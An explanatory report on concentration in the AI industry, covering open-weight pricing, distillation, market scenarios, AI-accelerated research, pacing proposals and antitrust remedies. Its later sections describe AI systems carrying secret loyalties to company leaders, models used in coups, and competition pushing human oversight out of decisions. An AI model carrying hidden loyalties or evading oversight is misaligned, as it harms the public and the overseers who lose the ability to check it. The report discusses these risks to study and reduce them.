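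DeepSeek similarly receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Open weights therefore put pressure on the leaders' prices but also cost their developers revenue that could have paid for the next model. Moonshot is trying to keep more of this money through its licence for Kimi K3, which requires larger hosting companies to sign a separate commercial agreement, though it is uncertain whether copyright law protects model weights.

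#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer can collect these outputs by sending the stronger model many questions, which lets it benefit from the leader's work without repeating all of it. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale.

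People disagree about how much it has helped them. Reuters reported in November that one US official described it as Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Distillation helps newcomers more directly than price cuts do, because it makes a good model cheaper to train. But it requires access to a stronger model, so it is better suited to following a leader closely than to overtaking one. OpenAI and Anthropic also place restrictions on using it to build competing models.

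#### Switching

Customers can take business away from a leader or split their work among several models. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase halved its AI spending by moving more of its employees to Chinese models, according to Fortune. The delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi what it calls "lower-level work".

This kind of switching can leave the most valuable work with the leaders, which would help explain how Anthropic receives half of the spending on OpenRouter while handling an eighth of the tokens. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate AI purchases by American businesses and describes the shift to open-weight models as minor. Customers' freedom to switch probably also helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI, so it can change the order of the leaders without letting a new company join them.

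### Would a bust help the challengers?

Cheaper models could also weaken investment in the leading companies. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) points out that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on frontier AI remaining scarce and lucrative. If investors stopped believing it would, they could stop funding new data centres.

A crash might still leave the industry more concentrated. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like those in the railway industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Companies with large profits from other businesses could wait out the losses and buy data centres cheaply from those that couldn't. The AI Now Institute similarly argues in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* that the big cloud companies can bear short-term losses and are among the best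 placed to gain in the long run.

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, a US share index with many technology companies, lost 5.5% on 5 November, and the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters linked the November fall partly to doubts about financing and returns on AI spending. But Anthropic completed its stock-market listing that month, so investors had not stopped funding the leaders, and the falls have not yet tested Wheeler's argument.

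It is also unclear which firms would absorb the others. Anthropic leads in revenue, but its compute commitments could make it an acquisition target in a bust rather than a buyer. The cloud companies look stronger, though they have also been borrowing heavily. 凤凰网 reports that net debt financing by five large US technology companies rose from $90 billion in all of 2025 to $163 billion in the first half of 2026.

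Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could support new products after a crash, which might benefit newcomers. People who had already downloaded a model could keep using it even if its developer failed.

### Four possible markets

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) sets out four scenarios for the AI market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital a company needs to build a competitive one.

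| | Less capital needed | More capital needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Interchangeable models** | Generic AI: models become cheap, and value moves to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: models are much alike, but only a few large companies can afford to make them |
| **Distinct models** | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields, often because of their own data | Big AI: each generation needs more compute, data and capital, which keeps smaller companies out |

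The Big AI scenario is the closest to "success to the successful". Gahntz considers it the only one that supports the assumptions behind the leading developers' very high valuations.

The leading developers' spending on compute currently points towards Brent Crude AI or Big AI. Which is closer may depend on the type of work. Models seem fairly interchangeable for routine tasks, where companies such as Coinbase and DoorDash have moved to cheaper ones. For other work, many customers still pay far more for Anthropic's models. How long they keep paying more will affect whether the leaders can keep funding their growth.

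Gahntz expects the companies that supply chips and compute to win in all four scenarios. Each new challenger would need their products too, so a few suppliers could hold a great deal of power even in a market with many successful developers.

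## When does concentration become a safety risk, and what could reduce it?

The safety concern is power concentration, in which a few people or organisations can make decisions that others cannot check. A company can dominate a market without having this kind of power if it still has to answer to courts, regulators, customers and its own staff. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei, who works in the industry, ranked AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres, frontier models and, in some cases, daily contact with many millions of people.

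To turn a market lead into that kind of power, a company would probably have to improve faster than its rivals could copy it, convert its wealth into political influence, and stop depending on people who could refuse to cooperate. Researchers have measured part of the first step, but the case for the other two rests mostly on argument.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Rivals have so far caught up with leading models within months. This could change if AI does much of the research, because a better model would help its developer build the next one sooner. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) argues that the first developer to automate its research could gain a lasting advantage if its rivals started far enough behind or automation gave it a large enough initial boost.

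Whether a company extends its lead by using AI to speed up its research depends largely on how soon its rivals can do the same. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when AI doubles its rate of progress. Three months later, its rival reaches the same point and doubles its rate too. The gap has grown from three months of progress at the old rate to six, but both companies are now moving twice as fast, so the rival is still three months behind. The lead, measured in months, grows only if something, such as secrecy or a shortage of compute, keeps the rival from speeding up as the leader did. Even a constant three-month lead could matter a great deal if progress became fast enough.

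The most detailed evidence of such a boost is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

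Five days later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures to move its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

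Both analyses are about speed, and neither shows that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals. METR studied only one company, and the forecast relies on METR's report more than on any other source. OpenAI seems to have sped up as well. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) measured how well 13 OpenAI models predicted unseen code after pretraining, before any further training. Their errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. AI may not be the main reason for the faster improvement. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user suggests that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then benefited from two years of ordinary research at once.

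An earlier speed-up did spread from one company to another. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models began to improve almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time developers introduced "reasoning" models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, points out that this was mainly a speed-up at OpenAI. Anthropic sped up similarly in late 2025 and caught up. On this reading, each company doubled its rate of improvement once, about a year apart, and Anthropic's recent progress may owe more to a training method it adopted late than to AI doing research.

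Secrecy could make the next speed-up harder to copy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could "accelerate other AI developers". But theft could still spread such knowledge. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, which would reduce the leader's advantage but create other dangers.

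### From wealth to political influence

Economic power can help a company obtain favourable laws, which then increase that power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of several loops that could reduce people's influence over the institutions they depend on.

They start from the fact that governments and companies currently need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Governments tax workers' income, so they have a financial reason to keep their citizens educated, healthy and reasonably content. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to listen to voters and more to listen to the companies. Elections would continue, but Hadshar adds that they might be too infrequent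 to have much influence if AI changed the economy very quickly.

AI companies are far from that position today. Hadshar notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, and Anthropic's annualised revenue of $81 billion is less than a tenth of 1%. But AI companies do lobby for favourable laws. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout lists some of their requests, including immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator only for AI, and federal law that would override state laws. The loop operates only if they get what they ask for, and the US government has strongly resisted the request on collusion.

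### Staff who can refuse

Very large projects, good or bad, have always needed many people. Hadshar points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Any of these workers can object, leak information or resign. The OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic, for example, acted on a disagreement with their employer. If AI systems did the same work, managers would no longer have to persuade people to do it.

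*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this to the seizure of governments. It warns about AI systems that are loyal to an institution's leader instead of its rules, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Hadshar's later article describes how such a coup might happen. A head of state could have military AI trained to obey him personally. Or a company's executives could build a hidden loyalty into a model, which might pass it on to later models that the army uses.

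Market concentration makes the second route more dangerous, because people outside the company would have to look for the hidden loyalty with weaker models. A rival with an equally good model could check more effectively.

There is no example of an AI-enabled coup to learn from. Coups have almost never succeeded in mature democracies, and armies may be slow to hand weapons to systems they don't fully trust. But a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country when other forces chose not to intervene.

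Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that could arise without a plot or a dominant company. Firms that insist on human oversight could lose business to firms that let AI decide, so competition would push people out of decisions. Breaking up the largest developers would not prevent this and might speed it up.

### Would fewer developers be safer?

Many people who worry about AI risk see advantages in having only a few frontier developers. A company with close rivals may skip safety tests because it fears falling behind. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that could gain speed by taking less care. They found that adding teams could increase the danger, especially when taking risks mattered more than skill.

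Fewer companies also have fewer relationships to manage. Five developers form 10 pairs and 20 developers form 190, and the two developers in each pair have to trust each other to keep an agreement. Oversight is easier too when there are fewer companies. METR's work at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Repeating it would take under three person-years at five developers and about 26 at fifty.

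Wide access also has dangers. If a model can help people attack computer networks or make weapons, each additional company that has it increases the risk of theft or misuse. A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them, and users can remove the model's safeguards.

These arguments favour a small number of companies if those companies are careful, which they may not be. Two closely matched rivals may race harder than ten that are far apart. A single company with a large lead could slow down and stay ahead, but outsiders would also be least able to check it. The number of developers probably matters less than how close the race between them is and whether anyone outside can inspect their work.

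### The dispute over pacing

These arguments came into conflict in 2026. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow frontier development, and Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. It also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

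OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on how well their models predict text. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's data to start the process and acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Twelve days later, Anthropic published its own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports sharing such measures but notes that this one leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

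The quick exchange supports the view that a few companies can cooperate more easily than many, but it also worries people who think the companies would cooperate against everyone else. US law usually forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, so AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the companies were sincere in asking for both regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators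 sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

#### Would pacing entrench the leaders?

Critics told NPR that a slowdown could strengthen the largest companies just as others were catching up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Whether that happens depends on what the rules limit.

A ceiling on capability would help the followers, because the leaders would reach it first and have to wait while the others kept improving. In early December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, so a three-month wait at the ceiling would let it almost catch up. A limit on compute growth would be better for the leaders, because if every company could increase its compute by the same percentage each year, their shares of compute would stay the same.

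Fixed costs would also favour the leaders. If testing and inspection cost each frontier developer $50 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but 5% of the revenue of a company that earned $1 billion. Amodei's proposal includes such costs, but the proposed wait would slow whichever company had the strongest model and weaken the research loop that could otherwise make that company's lead permanent.

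#### Is an exemption necessary?

The companies would need an exemption mainly for limits they negotiated among themselves. A government could impose limits by law. A company could also adopt its own limits without any agreement, as Pachocki proposes, although regulators might still ask whether companies that adopted the same limits had acted alone.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a debate over whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion or whether agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance seems more proportionate because it could let companies share test results and warn one another about dangerous behaviour without letting them fix prices or divide up customers.

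### How to weaken the loops

In *Thinking in Systems*, Meadows lists several ways out of "success to the successful". A society can limit the share any winner takes, level the starting positions, reward winners in ways that don't give them an advantage in the next round, and let the losers start a different game. Each has a rough equivalent in AI policy.

#### Limiting the winner's share

Merger and partnership review can stop a successful company from using its money to buy or control its rivals, but it has not stopped any of the best-known AI partnerships. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger in 2024 but cleared it. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside its merger rules because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. It reached similar decisions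 on Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. In the United States, the FTC's partnership study gathered information and did not challenge any of the deals.

Stricter review could have backfired. If regulators had blocked Amazon and Google from investing in Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have faced a weaker challenger.

Antitrust cases are also slow, and one against Meta took longer to reach a first ruling than Anthropic took to overtake OpenAI. The FTC sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025, partly because the market had changed so much, and the FTC appealed.

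#### Levelling the starting positions

Public compute weakens the link between a company's past success and its ability to train models, but current projects are much too small to produce a rival to the leaders. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has 5,448 Nvidia chips, or about 0.5% of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The EU plans "AI gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which would be more useful to a challenger. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, a gigafactory would still have less than a tenth of Anthropic's compute. Public compute on that scale is expensive, and a government that used it to build a frontier model would add another competitor to the race and might concentrate power in its own hands.

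Smaller public systems do little for competition, but they can help academics test the leaders' models, which makes the leaders easier to check.

Data portability lets users take their history to another service, which weakens the data flywheel and the habit of staying with one product. In September 2025 a US judge ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors, after finding that it had illegally maintained a search monopoly. Both sides appealed in early 2026. Sharing data creates privacy risks, and the benefit for AI developers may be small if usage data add little to a model's quality.

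Open weights give challengers a good model without the cost of training one, so the leader's model is less exclusive. They are probably the most effective of these remedies at present, and the hardest to reverse. A government could ask developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, or to delay release until defences are ready. A delay would preserve some of the leader's advantage, so its length should depend on how dangerous the model is.

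#### Keeping one round from deciding the next

When a cloud company invests in a developer on condition that the developer rents its data centres, the investment helps the cloud company stay ahead of its competitors. Limits on exclusive terms would let the developer take the money and buy compute elsewhere. But cloud companies might invest less if they couldn't count on the rent.

OpenAI and Anthropic have spread their spending across several suppliers, so the remaining problem is often the cost of moving. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch. In November 2025, the European Commission began to investigate whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law for the most powerful digital platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had recommended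 a similar step in July 2025, after finding that competition in cloud computing was not working well.

The judge in the Google case also barred exclusive deals for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app. This prevents Google from paying phone makers to shut out rival AI assistants, though it can still pay for a non-exclusive place on the phone.

Another proposal, from Amodei, is to delay using a winning model to build its successor. This would slow a feedback loop that ordinary antitrust law doesn't address.

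#### Letting losers move elsewhere

A company that can't afford to train a frontier model can specialise in a field such as medicine or law. Interoperability rules make this easier by requiring a large platform to work with other companies' products. A start-up could then offer a better legal assistant without also building an office suite or a phone. The objection is that an AI agent with access to many programs can do a lot of damage if someone hijacks it.

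Employees also need to be able to leave for a competitor or start one. California, where many AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that forbid employees from joining a competitor. This helps explain why researchers there can leave a leading company and start a rival.

#### Checks that don't depend on market share

Even a competitive market could contain a model with secret loyalties, so some remedies have to address power directly. Hadshar suggests alignment audits, which look for hidden goals in a model, and internal security to stop company staff from tampering with training. A company's leaders could remove these protections once they became inconvenient, which is a reason to give outsiders the right to inspect the protections.

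These measures do little about the suppliers at the top of the supply chain. US authorities can act against foreign companies whose conduct harms American customers, but they would struggle to break up TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands. Being the only company able to make a product is also usually legal if the company hasn't used unfair means to keep others out. A court could order ASML to change its contracts, but customers would still have nowhere else to buy an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Governments that want a second supplier would have to help build one, which would probably take many years.
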